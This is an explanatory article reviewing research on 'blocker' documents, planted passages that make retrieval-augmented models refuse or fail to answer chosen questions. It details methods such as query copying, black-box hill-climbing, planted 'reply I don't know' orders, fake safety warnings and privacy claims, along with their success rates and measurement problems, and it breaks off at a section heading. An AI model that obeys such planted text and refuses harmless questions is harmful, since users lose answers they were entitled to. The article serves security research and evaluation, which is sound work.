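# Blocker documents: how one planted passage makes a retrieval-augmented model refuse or fail

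## How a retrieval system answers a question, and what counts as blocking it

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system answers a question by fetching documents from a collection and then giving them to a language model along with the question. Without these documents, the model can draw only on its training, which doesn't cover last week's news or a company's internal files, and its answers sometimes include made-up facts. The documents help with both problems, but they also make the answer depend on whoever wrote them, and many collections include text from outsiders, such as web pages, wiki articles, forum posts and customer reviews.

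A blocker document exploits this dependence. An attacker plants it in the collection so that the system retrieves it for one chosen question and the model fails to answer. The model may refuse, reply that it has no information, or write a paragraph that doesn't contain an answer. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) named this attack jamming in *Machine Against the RAG* and classed it as denial of service, the family of attacks that stop a system from serving its users. They presented the study at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025.

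Blocking is a fairly small part of a larger field. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes the document collection as a particularly exposed part of a RAG system and traces many attacks to planted documents. It sorts those attacks by three objectives (accuracy, fairness and privacy), which do not include availability, the property that a blocker damages.

### From documents to an answer

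Before anyone asks a question, the system runs every document in its corpus, the collection it searches, through an embedding model. This neural network turns a piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. The system stores one vector per document.

When a question $Q$ arrives, the retriever, which finds documents, computes a vector for the question too. It then scores each document $d$ by the similarity of the two vectors, $\mathrm{sim}(E(Q), E(d))$, where $E$ is the embedding model and $\mathrm{sim}$ is usually the cosine of the angle between the vectors or their dot product. The retriever passes on the $k$ documents with the highest scores, the "top k". Shafran and colleagues mostly set $k$ to 5. Their two test collections, Natural Questions (NQ) and MS-MARCO, hold over 2.6 million Wikipedia documents and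 over 8.8 million web documents respectively, so the model receives only a tiny fraction of the collection for each question.

The score measures only how closely a document resembles the question, not who wrote it or whether it is true. A passage that repeats the question will tend to rank high. Some systems add keyword matching to the vector comparison (hybrid retrieval) or have another model re-score the shortlist (reranking). *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks against both. These additions also rank by relevance, so they don't check who wrote a document either.

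The generator, the language model that writes the reply, then receives a prompt containing the retrieved documents, the question and some instructions from the system's operator. Shafran and colleagues instructed the model to rely only on the supplied documents, to use no prior knowledge, and to reply "I don't know" if the documents did not contain enough information to answer. Li and colleagues followed the same convention, and they report that earlier attack studies did too.

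The instruction is meant to keep the model from guessing when the search has turned up nothing useful. But it also stops the model from falling back on its training, so even a model that learned the capital of France is supposed to reply that it doesn't know if the five passages leave Paris out. The instruction also allows the model not to answer, which is the behaviour an attacker wants to trigger.

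Retrieval-augmented models leave many questions unanswered even without an attack. Shafran and colleagues put 100 questions to each combination of model, embedding model and collection. With a clean corpus, the number that went unanswered ranged from 7 (Vicuna-7B on MS-MARCO) to 51 (Llama-3.1 8B on NQ). A user who gets an "I don't know" therefore has little reason to suspect an attack.

### Grounds for not answering

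Shafran and colleagues chose three replies for their attack to aim at, each of which gives a different reason for withholding an answer:

- **Insufficient information.** The model replies that the documents do not contain enough to go on.
- **Safety.** The model replies that an answer might encourage something harmful.
- **Correctness.** The model replies that it cannot give out false or misleading information.

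Current models already produce all three replies in ordinary use. The first is an abstention, in which the model declines because information is missing or uncertain. The second is a refusal based on safety, law or policy. The correctness reply fits neither category neatly, because it is worded like a policy but based on doubt about the evidence.

The wording of a reply is generally a poor guide to why the model didn't answer. Li and colleagues collected 212 cases in which their attack, which surrounds a harmless question with invented risks, had made the model reply "I don't know". They removed the line of the prompt that prescribes this phrase, kept everything else the same, and ran the cases again. The model explicitly refused in 206 of them. Li and colleagues conclude that most of the original replies were protective refusals worded as abstentions. That is probably right for this attack,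 but the paper's general definition of a refusal also includes replies in which the model only reports being unable to answer, so some of the 206 may be abstentions in different words.

A system can also fail to answer a question without explicitly refusing. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, call this a soft failure and illustrate it with a question about the origin of the song "Hotel California". A working system gives the answer, while a jammed one returns an "I don't know" response. In a soft failure, the model discusses the song and mentions conflicts between sources that the attacker made up, but never gives a definite answer.

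### What the attacker can do, and why anyone would

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can see and change. Shafran and colleagues assume that the attacker can add one document to the corpus and keep editing it, as contributors to Wikipedia or Reddit can, but cannot remove or alter anyone else's documents. Often the attacker cannot see those documents either. For example, a customer who leaves feedback with a company cannot see the other feedback in its database.

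The documents that hold the answer therefore stay in the corpus, and the retriever still finds them. When it returns five documents ($k = 5$), a retrieved blocker shares the prompt with four clean ones and has to outweigh them. This puts the attacker at a disadvantage compared with a jailbreaker, who words a request to get around a model's safety rules and usually writes most of the text the model receives.

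The attack uses only one document per question, partly for stealth. A burst of fake reviews from new accounts is easy to notice, and a system can defeat copies by retrieving only unique reviews. Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues also keep to one document per question. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) does the same for an attack that plants false answers, which suggests that the limit has become a common standard for attacks on these systems, not just for blocking.

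Shafran and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the exact wording of the question, which is generous to the attacker. They argue that many deployments receive predictable questions, such as those from a standardised questionnaire or a fixed set of phrasings built into the product. That seems fair for a compliance tool but less so for an open chat window. They also assume that the language model, instructions and $k$ are the same when the victim asks the question as when the attacker prepared the document.

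Shafran and colleagues suggest several motives for blocking an answer. A business owner might want to keep bad reviews on Yelp or Tripadvisor out of AI-written summaries. Someone with a criminal record might want to suppress answers that draw on court records or old news stories, and a bad employee might do the same for questions about customer complaints. A party to a lawsuit or an inspection could try to hide facts from a system that reviews legal documents or checks regulatory compliance. In each case, the attacker can't delete the unwanted record but can add a document to the same collection.

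The experiments did not reproduce these scenarios. They used questions from public benchmarks, such as how many seasons a television series has. The results are therefore only limited evidence of how well a blocker would work among two hundred angry restaurant reviews.

### Two terms: black-box access and prompt injection

In a white-box attack, the attacker can see inside the target, which may mean seeing the model's weights, its gradients (which show how a small change to the input would change the output), or at least the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the text of the reply. Shafran and colleagues assume black-box access, and their attacker does not know which language model or embedding model the target uses, or how many documents it retrieves.

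"Black-box" attacks differ, however, in how much contact the attacker has with the target system. In the study by Shafran and colleagues, the attacker may question the system repeatedly and revise the document after each reply. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* allows at most six questions beforehand, one planted document, and one question afterward to check the result. Li and colleagues allow no repeated probing. Their attacker develops the document on a surrogate model, which the attacker can run privately, and then plants it in a system whose workings are unknown. The difference matters to operators because repeated questioning leaves a trail in the logs that developing the document on a surrogate does not.

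Prompt injection is text in a model's input data that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. It works because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. The survey *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which the user types the malicious instruction, from indirect injection, in which the instruction is in a retrieved document, web page or log. RAG systems are exposed to indirect injection because they automatically insert retrieved documents into the prompt, and the model may treat them as trusted context.

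Shafran and colleagues count any poisoning of a RAG corpus as indirect prompt injection, whether or not the planted text contains an instruction. The narrower sense, which requires an instruction, is more useful for thinking about blockers. A document that only makes a false claim and leaves the model to draw the conclusion gives a filter trained to spot commands much less to detect than one that contains an instruction not to answer.

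### When a question counts as blocked

A blocker has to get past the retriever and then affect the generator, so success has two conditions. Call the question that the attacker wants to suppress the target query, $q$. Li and colleagues write the conditions as

$$d \in R(q, K'; k) \quad \text{and} \quad G(q, D) \in Y_{\text{refusal}}$$

Here $d$ is the blocker, $K'$ is the corpus with the blocker added, and $R$ returns $D$, the set of the top $k$ documents from $K'$. $G$ is the generator's reply, and $Y_{\text{refusal}}$ is the set of replies that decline to answer, which for Li and colleagues includes "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues use a similar pair of conditions for soft failures and point out that meeting one makes the other harder to meet. The document must be close enough to the question to rank high, but text that close often helps to answer it.

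There is a further requirement, which the formula leaves out: the system must have answered the question before the blocker arrived. Shafran and colleagues call a query jammed only if the clean system answers it and the poisoned one does not, and they drop from the count every question that failed already, since no attacker has a reason to jam it. The attack success rate is then

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{questions answered without the blocker and unanswered with it}}{\text{questions answered without the blocker}}$$

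Suppose a tester puts 100 questions to a clean system and 13 go unanswered. The tester then plants a blocker for each of the other 87, and 52 of those go unanswered. The attack success rate is 52/87, or 59.8%. Counting the 13 as successes would raise the rate to 65/100, or 65%, but it would credit the attacker for questions the system could not answer anyway.

Suppose also that, in the invented case, the retriever put the blocker in the top $k$ for 78 of the 87 questions, and that all 52 failures were among those 78. The retrieval rate, the share of target queries for which the blocker reaches the generator, is then 89.7%. Two thirds of the questions where the blocker was retrieved (52 of 78) went unanswered. Multiplying the two rates gives the same 59.8%, but an operator can learn more from them separately, because they show whether an ineffective blocker was seldom retrieved or was retrieved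 but resisted by the generator.

Excluding questions that the clean system already failed to answer can change the success rate considerably. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the target, Li and colleagues report success rates of 76.3% on NQ, 68.5% on MS-MARCO and 94.5% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one document. Without the exclusion, the rates would be 87.0%, 76.5% and 98.5%. If the excluded questions stayed unanswered under attack, these gaps imply that the clean system had already failed on roughly 45% of the NQ questions and around 70% of the HotpotQA questions. The 94.5% would then apply to only about 30% of the HotpotQA questions. Comparisons between models need the same care because their percentages can cover different numbers of questions. In the figures from Shafran and colleagues, one percentage covers 93 questions and another only 49.

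A person or an automated method also has to judge whether a reply answers the question. Matching fixed phrases misses too many refusals, because models decline in many different ways. Measuring how closely a reply resembles a typical refusal doesn't help either. When Shafran and colleagues jammed the question about the seasons of the series *Goliath*, the reply began by saying that the documents had no information on the number of seasons, yet its similarity score was 0.78 against the original answer and only 0.34 against the intended refusal.

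They used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and added a search for the words "I don't know" to catch cases it missed. In a manual check of over a hundred replies, the model's verdict matched the human one more than 90% of the time. Li and colleagues checked 17,300 verdicts by GPT-5.2 and found that it mistook answers for refusals in 0.80% of cases and refusals for answers in 0.39%.

The judge in the study by Shafran and colleagues does not check whether an answer is right. A reply counts as an answer even if it names the wrong chief executive for a company, or gives a name but expresses uncertainty. Under this rule, a planted document that turned a correct answer into a false one would count as a failed attempt at jamming.

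## The first jamming study: random-looking text found by trial and error

Shafran and colleagues released the first version of their study in June 2024. They tested whether a single planted document could stop a RAG system from answering a question when the attacker could see only the system's replies. They built the target systems from standard parts. Each system searched either NQ or MS-MARCO with one of two openly available embedding models, GTR-base or Contriever. It then passed the top five documents to one of six open language models: Llama-2 and Vicuna in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Llama-3.1 8B, and Mistral 7B.

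The researchers drew 100 questions at random from each collection. For every question that the clean system answered, they made blockers aimed at each of the three replies described earlier (insufficient information, safety and correctness). They measured a separate success rate for each of the 72 combinations of collection, embedding model, language model and intended reply.

### Two parts with separate jobs

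Each blocker is two pieces of text joined end to end. The first gets the document retrieved, and the second is supposed to stop the model from answering. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) build the planted documents in *PoisonedRAG* the same way, but their second part makes the model say something false.

The first part copies the target question word for word, which is usually enough to make the document rank high. Over 97% of the blockers reached the top five. About half of the blockers on MS-MARCO (50%) and most of those on NQ (82%) ranked first, ahead of every genuine document.

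Shafran and colleagues also found that the system never retrieved a blocker written for one question when asked another question in the test. An operator who tested a poisoned system with a few other questions would therefore see nothing wrong.

An attacker who knows the exact wording of the question can therefore get the planted passage retrieved with little difficulty, but the second piece of text is harder to produce.

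### Three ways to write the second part

The simplest method is an instruction telling the model which reply to give. It takes no computation and reads like ordinary prose. But it is prompt injection in the narrow sense, so it works only on models that obey commands in their documents, and developers were already training models to ignore such commands.

The second method, which Shafran and colleagues adapted from Zou and colleagues, uses another language model to write the passage. The attacker gives GPT-4 the question and the intended refusal and asks for a passage that would cause that refusal. Most of the resulting passages contain no instruction.

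This method depends heavily on the helper model. For a question about where the film *Daddy's Home 2* was shot, GPT-4 wrote a passage claiming that the details were hard to establish, and the RAG system failed to answer. For the same question, Claude 3 Opus wrote an accurate description of the film, which did not stop the system from answering. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus halved the success rate on average. GPT-4 sometimes refused to help. When it was asked for a blocker for a question about why France supported the American War of Independence, it replied that the request did not fit with providing accurate historical information.

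An attacker could also write the passage by hand, as an earlier attack called BadRAG did. Shafran and colleagues found this completely ineffective with only one document per question.

The third method, black-box optimisation, is the study's own contribution. It starts from filler and changes it piece by piece, keeping the changes that move the system's reply closer to a refusal. The resulting text isn't meant to make sense and looks like a random string of words and word fragments.

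### The search, step by step

The search is a form of hill climbing, which makes small changes to a candidate, keeps the ones that raise its score and stops when no change helps. The candidate is a string of 50 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. All 50 start as the same punctuation mark. The attacker also picks a target refusal, an example of the kind of reply the attacker wants the system to give.

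1. The attacker makes a batch of 32 variants of the document, each with one token changed.
2. The attacker puts each variant into the corpus in turn, asks the target question and records the reply.
3. An embedding model of the attacker's own turns each reply into a vector and compares it with the vector of the target refusal.
4. The attacker keeps the variant whose reply came closest to the refusal, provided that it beats the current document.
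5. The attacker repeats the process from the new document and stops when the score no longer improves.

If $s$ is the string of tokens, $q$ the question, $D_s$ the set of retrieved documents including the blocker, $G$ the generator and $t$ the target refusal, then the search tries to find

$$\max_{s}\ \cos\big(E_a(G(q, D_s)),\ E_a(t)\big)$$

$E_a$ is the attacker's embedding model, which can differ from the one the target uses for retrieval. The formula's only input from the target system is $G(q, D_s)$, the text of the reply, which any user can see.

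Suppose, with invented numbers, the current document produces a reply that scores 0.41. Of the 32 variants, 25 leave the reply unchanged, six lower the score, and one raises the score to 0.44 by making the model add that the documents are unclear on this point. The attacker keeps that variant and changes another token. No single step has to produce a refusal, as long as some steps move the reply closer to one.

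Jailbreaking methods often run a similar search with white-box access to the model. To test how much that access helps an attacker, Shafran and colleagues adapted AutoDAN, a jailbreaking method that keeps a population of candidate texts and recombines the better ones. They ran it on Llama-2 7B with 20 questions, once with their similarity score and once with AutoDAN's original score, which needs the model's word probabilities. With the question placed in front of each document, the similarity version jammed 35% to 50% of the questions, the probability version 35% to 55%, and hill climbing 30% to 45%. Each question is worth five percentage points, so these differences mean little, but there is no sign that access to the probabilities would have helped much.

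### What the search costs

The method works with only black-box access to the target, but it has to query the target many times. The planted text needs no explicit instruction, and no second language model is needed to write it.

The search took 160 rounds on average, with 32 variants per round, or about 5,000 replies for one blocked question. In an independent comparison of attacks, Li and colleagues counted 3,913 model calls and about 3.5 million tokens per question for this method. On two A40 graphics cards, a round took about 8 seconds for the 7B models and 12 seconds for the 13B models, so a typical blocker took 20 to 30 minutes.

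That is easy on the attacker's own machine. On someone else's system, the attacker would have to edit the same document thousands of times, wait for the system to re-index it after each edit, and then ask the same question again. On a wiki or a review site, someone would very likely notice. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that many real attackers could send only a few queries, and that the collection might change after the attacker finishes the document but before a victim asks the question. They leave both problems to future work.

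An attacker could avoid the exposure by building a private copy of the target system and running the search there. But the blocker would then have to work on the real system even if the copy isn't exact, and the study's transfer tests suggest that it usually wouldn't.

### Why the search score cannot show whether the attack worked

The search uses similarity to a refusal to measure progress, but this similarity doesn't reliably show whether a question was jammed. The *Goliath* reply from the previous section gave no number of seasons, yet it scored much closer to the original answer than to the attacker's target refusal.

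The likely reason is that embedding models place texts mainly by topic. The jammed reply named the series, mentioned Amazon and discussed the show's production and release, so it covered the same subject as the original answer. The target refusal was a generic sentence that could apply to any question. Leaving out the number, which was all the user cared about, hardly affects the vector.

Across all replies, the two similarity scores are negatively correlated, at −0.61 on NQ and −0.58 on MS-MARCO. But the scores of jammed and unjammed replies overlap so much that Shafran and colleagues found neither score could reliably tell them apart, and no weighted sum of the two did better.

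The search can still use the score because it compares only replies to the same question. The subject stays the same between variants, so a small rise in the score may well mean that the model has become more hesitant. Judging success is harder because it requires a single cut-off that works for every question and every way of declining.

Shafran and colleagues therefore used a judge model. They showed it some labelled examples and reduced the randomness of its output as far as OpenAI's service allowed. It made mistakes in both directions. One reply named Johann Sebastian Bach as the greatest English composer of the Baroque period. The judge marked this as no answer, but the human checker counted it as an answer because the study's rules count wrong answers as answers. Another reply, to a question about who sang a certain song, began with "I don't know" and then named two singers who had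 performed it. The judge counted this as an answer, but the human did not. The researchers added the phrase search because of cases like this one.

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three common ways to detect refusals: searching for set phrases, using a small model trained to recognise refusals, and asking a general-purpose language model to judge. Phrase lists need the least computation, but they tend to miss refusals rather than flag false ones. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a list of 31 phrases on 200 responses from 32 models. The list was right 93% of the time when it flagged a refusal, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined in indirect language. A judge model trained for the task was 90% accurate on the same responses and agreed with the human consensus about as well as the human annotators agreed with each other.

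Phrase matching can do better than that. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), it matched the human consensus on 90.0% of responses, compared with 96.3% for a trained classifier. Its accuracy presumably depends on how formulaic the refusals are. Jammed replies are hard to match because their wording varies, which is also why Shafran and colleagues' similarity scores failed. In an attack study, a missed refusal counts as a failed attack, so a phrase list would probably make jamming look rarer than it is.

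Judge models have done fairly well in other recent checks. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), one matched the human label on 95 of 100 examples. Results outside English are more mixed. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), native speakers of several Indian languages reviewed a judge's labels. Agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, ranged from 0.85 in Tamil to 0.91 in Hindi, except in Telugu, where it was 0.56. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements in Telugu, so the problem may lie with those prompts more than with the language. Even so, anyone running a system in a language other than English should check some verdicts by hand before trusting a jamming rate.

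The judge's occasional errors in the jamming study make little difference to a success rate of 60%, but they matter much more for a rate of 5%, which a few misjudged replies could produce without any attack.

### How often the blockers worked

Across the 72 combinations, the optimised blockers jammed between 28% and 73% of the questions, with an average of almost exactly 50%. The highest figure comes from Llama-3.1 on NQ with the Contriever embedding model. The clean system had answered only 49 questions in that combination, so 73% is about 36 questions.

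Which reply the attacker aimed for made almost no difference. The averages are 50% for insufficient information, 51% for safety and 48% for correctness. The choice of language model mattered far more: Llama-2 7B failed on 65% of questions on average and Mistral 7B on 36%. (Shafran and colleagues noticed that models with better safety scores tended to be easier to jam.)

The other two methods gave less even results. The table shows the results on NQ with Contriever. Each cell gives the percentages of questions jammed when the attacker aimed for insufficient information, safety and correctness, in that order.

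| Language model | Optimised text | Explicit instruction | Text by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 61 / 68 / 67 | 87 / 80 / 38 | 47 / 32 / 30 |
| Llama-2 13B | 60 / 56 / 52 | 87 / 61 / 61 | 47 / 25 / 32 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 67 / 73 / 63 | 73 / 47 / 55 | 53 / 33 / 39 |
| Vicuna 7B | 45 / 51 / 50 | 77 / 82 / 22 | 28 / 19 / 18 |
| Vicuna 13B | 50 / 42 / 46 | 86 / 50 / 50 | 20 / 11 / 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 34 / 45 / 35 | 82 / 21 / 23 | 29 / 19 / 15 |

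Explicit instructions worked better than optimised text on every model when the attacker wanted the system to claim that it lacked information. Their success rate reached 90% in other settings, but it fell to 21% on Mistral when the instruction asked for a safety refusal, and to 6% on MS-MARCO with the other embedding model. These models evidently followed instructions to say that they lacked information much more often than instructions to call a harmless question dangerous.

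Shafran and colleagues describe their optimised blockers as worse than instructions on NQ and better on MS-MARCO. On MS-MARCO, the optimised blockers averaged 47% against 43% for instructions, but instructions did better for the insufficient-information reply, with 58% against 48%. The optimised blockers had the higher average because they did better on the other two replies. An attacker who didn't care which reply the model gave would have done better with a one-line instruction, as long as the model obeyed it.

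The text written by GPT-4 was the weakest of the three in almost every combination, ranging from 1% to 53%. It would also be the hardest to spot, because only this method produces a natural-looking passage without an explicit command. The optimised text is easy to detect automatically because it doesn't read like normal language.

The blocker takes one of the five places in the prompt, so it might push out the genuine document with the answer, whatever tokens it contains. This explains only a small part of the effect. Shafran and colleagues tested it on three of the models with a subset of 50 questions. When they left the blocker out and retrieved only four documents, 10% of the questions went unanswered on Llama-2 7B, 5% on Mistral and none on Vicuna 7B.

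The researchers also planted documents that contained the question but no optimised text. The search's starting document, which contained the question and 50 punctuation marks, jammed 22% to 24% of the questions on Llama-2 7B, 7% to 10% on Mistral and none on Vicuna. The question followed by random tokens jammed at most 15% on any of the three models. On a comparable set of questions, blockers optimised to produce the insufficient-information reply jammed 66% on Llama-2 7B, 47% on Mistral and 39% on Vicuna. The search therefore accounts for most of the jamming, although on Llama-2 7B the starting document alone achieved about a third of the optimised blockers' success rate.

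Longer strings did not jam more questions. On Llama-2 7B, 10-token strings jammed 68% of the questions and 100-token strings jammed 56%. The search never changed 88% of the original filler tokens in the 100-token strings.

Adding more blockers made the attack less successful. On Llama-2 7B, the success rate was 66% with one blocker per question, 44% with two and 46% with three. The other two models showed the same pattern. Each blocker worked about as well as the others when planted alone, so Shafran and colleagues suspect that blockers optimised separately push the model in different and possibly contradictory directions. That seems plausible, since the search tuned each one to a prompt that contained four genuine documents and no other blocker. The drop in success also suggests that the effect is quite fragile, because a modest change to the rest of the prompt weakened it.

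### Blockers seldom carry over to another model

To test whether blockers transfer between language models, Shafran and colleagues optimised them against one model and planted them in a system that used another. They kept the same collection (NQ) and embedding model (GTR-base), and counted only questions that both models answered without a blocker present. This is an easy test, because a real attacker's private copy would probably differ from the target system in more than the language model.

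When blockers made for one of the six open models were used against another, success rates fell to between 0% and 19%. Llama-3.1 was the most affected, at 13% to 19%, while the rate against Mistral never went above 8%.

Even these figures may overstate how much of the attack carries over. On Llama-2 7B, blockers made for other models jammed 1% to 16% of the questions, while the starting document, which had no optimised text, jammed 22% to 24%. On Mistral, the transferred blockers jammed 0% to 8%, against 7% to 10% for the starting document. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different numbers of questions, but it gives no reason to think that the optimised tokens had any effect on these two models beyond that of a copy of the question and some filler.

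Shafran and colleagues contrast this with jailbreaks, which can transfer between models. They attribute the difference to the disadvantage described earlier, that whoever writes a blocker controls only a small part of the prompt. They suggest that optimising against several models at once might help, as it has for jailbreaks, but they didn't try it. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, in which the search finds tokens that suit one model and one set of surrounding documents.

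The same blockers did slightly worse against eight larger or commercial models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1. No success rate exceeded 13%, and most were below 10%. Some of these models, or the services around them, declined harmless questions before any attack. Gemini 1.5 Pro did not answer a question about where *Sex and the City* is set, because the question triggered a filter for sexually explicit content.

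Finally, Shafran and colleagues ran the search directly against three commercial models, with the insufficient-information reply as the target and an earlier stopping point to save money. Out of ten questions, it jammed three on GPT-4o mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Three out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The attack can therefore work on a commercial model that the attacker reaches only through its public interface, but ten questions are too few to estimate how often with any precision. Shafran and colleagues call their evidence on larger models inconclusive.

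The models in the study all date from 2023 and 2024, so its success rates are not reliable estimates for current systems. When Li and colleagues tried the attack on GPT-5.2, it jammed between 19.5% and 25.2% of the questions, depending on the collection.

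## Documents that order a refusal or contain a forbidden request

Optimised text takes thousands of queries to produce, and it seldom works on models other than the one the attacker tuned it on. Ordinary sentences may avoid both problems, because an attacker can write them without contacting the target system and the same wording might affect many models. Shafran and colleagues found that a plain instruction could block answers to more questions than their optimised text, provided the model obeyed it. Four other studies, released between May 2024 and April 2025, also built blockers from ordinary sentences. Two planted an order not to answer, and two planted text meant to trigger the model's safety training.

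### An order that covers every question about a brand

Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, planted one passage that the retriever returns for any question containing a chosen "trigger" word, such as a company's name. An attacker who wants to suppress answers about Netflix therefore doesn't have to guess how users will phrase their questions. The researchers mainly had in mind systems that search files on a user's own computer, where an attacker could deliver the passage by spam email.

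The passage has up to three parts: tokens that get it retrieved, a command to the model, and an optimised string that helps to overcome the model's safety training. The researchers needed the string for some goals, such as making a model threaten its user, but not for refusals. A one-sentence command to reply "I don't know" was enough on all four open models they tested. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that refusals are easier to cause because RAG systems already tend not to answer when they are uncertain.

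Getting the passage retrieved was harder. When the researchers simply repeated the trigger many times, the passage never reached the top five, because the retriever compares overall meaning and doesn't just look for a word. They therefore used white-box access to the embedding model to search for better tokens. They took $n$ ordinary questions $q_j$, made a copy of each with the trigger $t$ added, and looked for a passage $p$ that minimises

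$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[\mathrm{sim}\big(E(p), E(q_j)\big) - \mathrm{sim}\big(E(p), E(q_j \oplus t)\big)\Big]$$

where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. The value falls when the passage moves away from the ordinary questions or closer to the ones with the trigger. The search needed a fairly long string to work. With "Xbox" as the trigger, the passage missed the top five for 82.3% of questions when the string had 32 tokens, but for only 4% when it had 128.

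The researchers tried 198 trigger words taken from real search questions, and only about half worked more than once. The tokens are also specific to one embedding model. A passage made for Contriever reached the top five results only 16% of the time with a fine-tuned version of Contriever, and never with two other embedding models. Changing the collection mattered much less. A passage prepared with MS-MARCO was always retrieved from NQ.

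The table shows the percentage of MS-MARCO questions that went unanswered before and after the researchers planted the passage. The system used Contriever and retrieved five documents. Each figure is an average over three runs with 25 questions.

| Language model | iPhone | Netflix | Spotify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 52.0 → 93.3 | 50.7 → 86.7 | 50.7 → 92.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 13.3 → 88.0 | 33.3 → 97.3 | 16.0 → 100.0 |
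| Gemma 7B | 49.3 → 80.0 | 57.3 → 85.3 | 57.3 → 66.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.7 → 74.6 | 12.0 → 93.3 | 18.6 → 81.3 |

The second number in each pair is the study's success rate, which includes questions the system failed to answer even without the attack. These failures inflate the rate most for the Gemma models, which left about half the questions unanswered without an attack. For Gemma 7B and Spotify, the passage added only 9.4 percentage points. If all the earlier failures stayed failures, the passage blocked 22% of the questions the system had answered without it (9.4 of 42.7 points), compared with the reported 66.7%. Excluding the earlier failures makes much less difference for Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 7B.

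The same kind of order worked on 50.7% to 68.0% of questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo and on 10.7% to 25.3% with GPT-4. Chaudhari and colleagues don't report rates for these two models without the attack, so some of the GPT-4 failures may be ordinary abstentions. They also tested their method on ChatRTX, an Nvidia program that answers questions from a user's own files. Their conclusion lists refusals among the results, but the ChatRTX experiments they describe covered only biased answers and leaked documents.

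### An order presented as a safety warning

A plain order to refuse can fail because it doesn't help to answer the question. Some systems filter out unhelpful text between the retriever and the generator, and the generator may also prefer the genuine evidence. *SafeRAG* (Liang, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a set of Chinese-language security tests for RAG systems, includes an attack called white denial of service, which is designed to get around both obstacles.

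The planted text follows a fixed template that repeats the target query, which gets it retrieved, and then claims that the other documents are badly distorted and that the model should decline for safety reasons. It also includes a request that any filter leave the warning intact. Liang and colleagues reasoned that a system would treat a safety warning as well-meant and important, and so be less likely to discard it.

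They tested the attack on 100 questions about Chinese news from August and September 2024. An AI model drafted the questions and picked out eight supporting passages for each, and the researchers checked them by hand. The generator received two texts, one of them planted. Liang and colleagues report how often the attack failed, which gives these success rates:

| Language model | Attack success rate |
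|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% |
| DeepSeek | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| Qwen 14B | 71% |
| Qwen 7B | 43% |
| Baichuan 13B | 0% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 0% |

Liang and colleagues suggest that more powerful models may be more sensitive to this kind of attack. The results fit that idea only loosely, since Baichuan 13B and Qwen 14B are almost the same size but gave very different results. The two models with a rate of zero may also just have been worse at following instructions.

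The 84% attack success rate for GPT-4 probably overstates how many questions went unanswered, because the study counts an attack as successful when refusal wording appears in the reply. A second measure tests how well a judge model can sort true statements from false ones using only the reply, with 1 as a perfect score. GPT-4 scored 0.48 on this measure, close to the 0.51 for ChatGLM, which the attack never affected. GPT-4 is unlikely to have scored that high if 84% of its replies were bare refusals, so some of them presumably contained a refusal and at least part of the answer.

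GPT-4 was much more resistant in *Phantom*, where the order worked at most 25.3% of the time. The safety wording may explain some of the difference, but the planted text also made up half of the retrieved documents in SafeRAG, compared with a fifth in *Phantom*. Neither study varied the wording while keeping that share the same, so their results don't show how much the safety wording helped.

In SafeRAG's tests, a filter that checks whether a text supports an answer made almost no difference, but a tool that compresses the retrieved text often removed the warning. The attack worked best when the researchers inserted the planted text after the filter, which a real attacker usually couldn't do.

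### A claim that the documents are private

The same warning can work without an order if it makes the model treat answering as a violation of one of its rules. *BadRAG* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach "alignment as an attack", where alignment is the training that makes a model follow its developers' rules on matters such as privacy and offensive content. The attacker picks one of these rules and plants text that makes harmless material appear to fall under it. In the experiments, the planted text claimed that all the retrieved material was private information.

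BadRAG also relies on triggers, but it uses a group of words related to one topic, such as a political party and its best-known members. The attacker first prepares a passage for each word, then groups passages with similar vectors and produces one merged passage for each group. With Contriever, one of ten merged passages ranked first for 98.2% of the NQ questions that contained a trigger and 0.21% of those that didn't. Without the grouping, ten passages reached 29.6% on questions with a trigger, and 200 reached 71.5%. As in *Phantom*, the attacker needs white-box access to the embedding model. The method worked less well on other embedding models, with first-place rates on NQ of 61.6% for ANCE and 13.9% for DPR.

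On NQ, the privacy claim made GPT-4 refuse 74.6% of questions, Llama-2 7B 82.9% and Claude 3 Opus 99.5%. The rates on two other collections were within four percentage points of these. The models almost never refused without the planted passages, so the passages caused nearly all of these refusals. Xue and colleagues attribute Claude's higher rate to stronger alignment. That may be right, but the three models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish it.

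They also compared the claim with an instruction to ignore all the retrieved material, which led GPT-4 to refuse only 2.38% of the time. This baseline isn't very informative, because a model that ignores its documents can still answer from its training, and GPT-4 kept an accuracy of 89.3%. An order to refuse, like the one in *Phantom*, would have been a fairer comparison.

The number of planted passages may explain why this worked when handwritten passages had failed for Shafran and colleagues, who planted only one per question. Xue and colleagues planted ten passages for related words, and the retriever may have returned several of them at once. If it did, the model would have received the same claim more than once and fewer genuine documents.

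### A harmful request next to a harmless question

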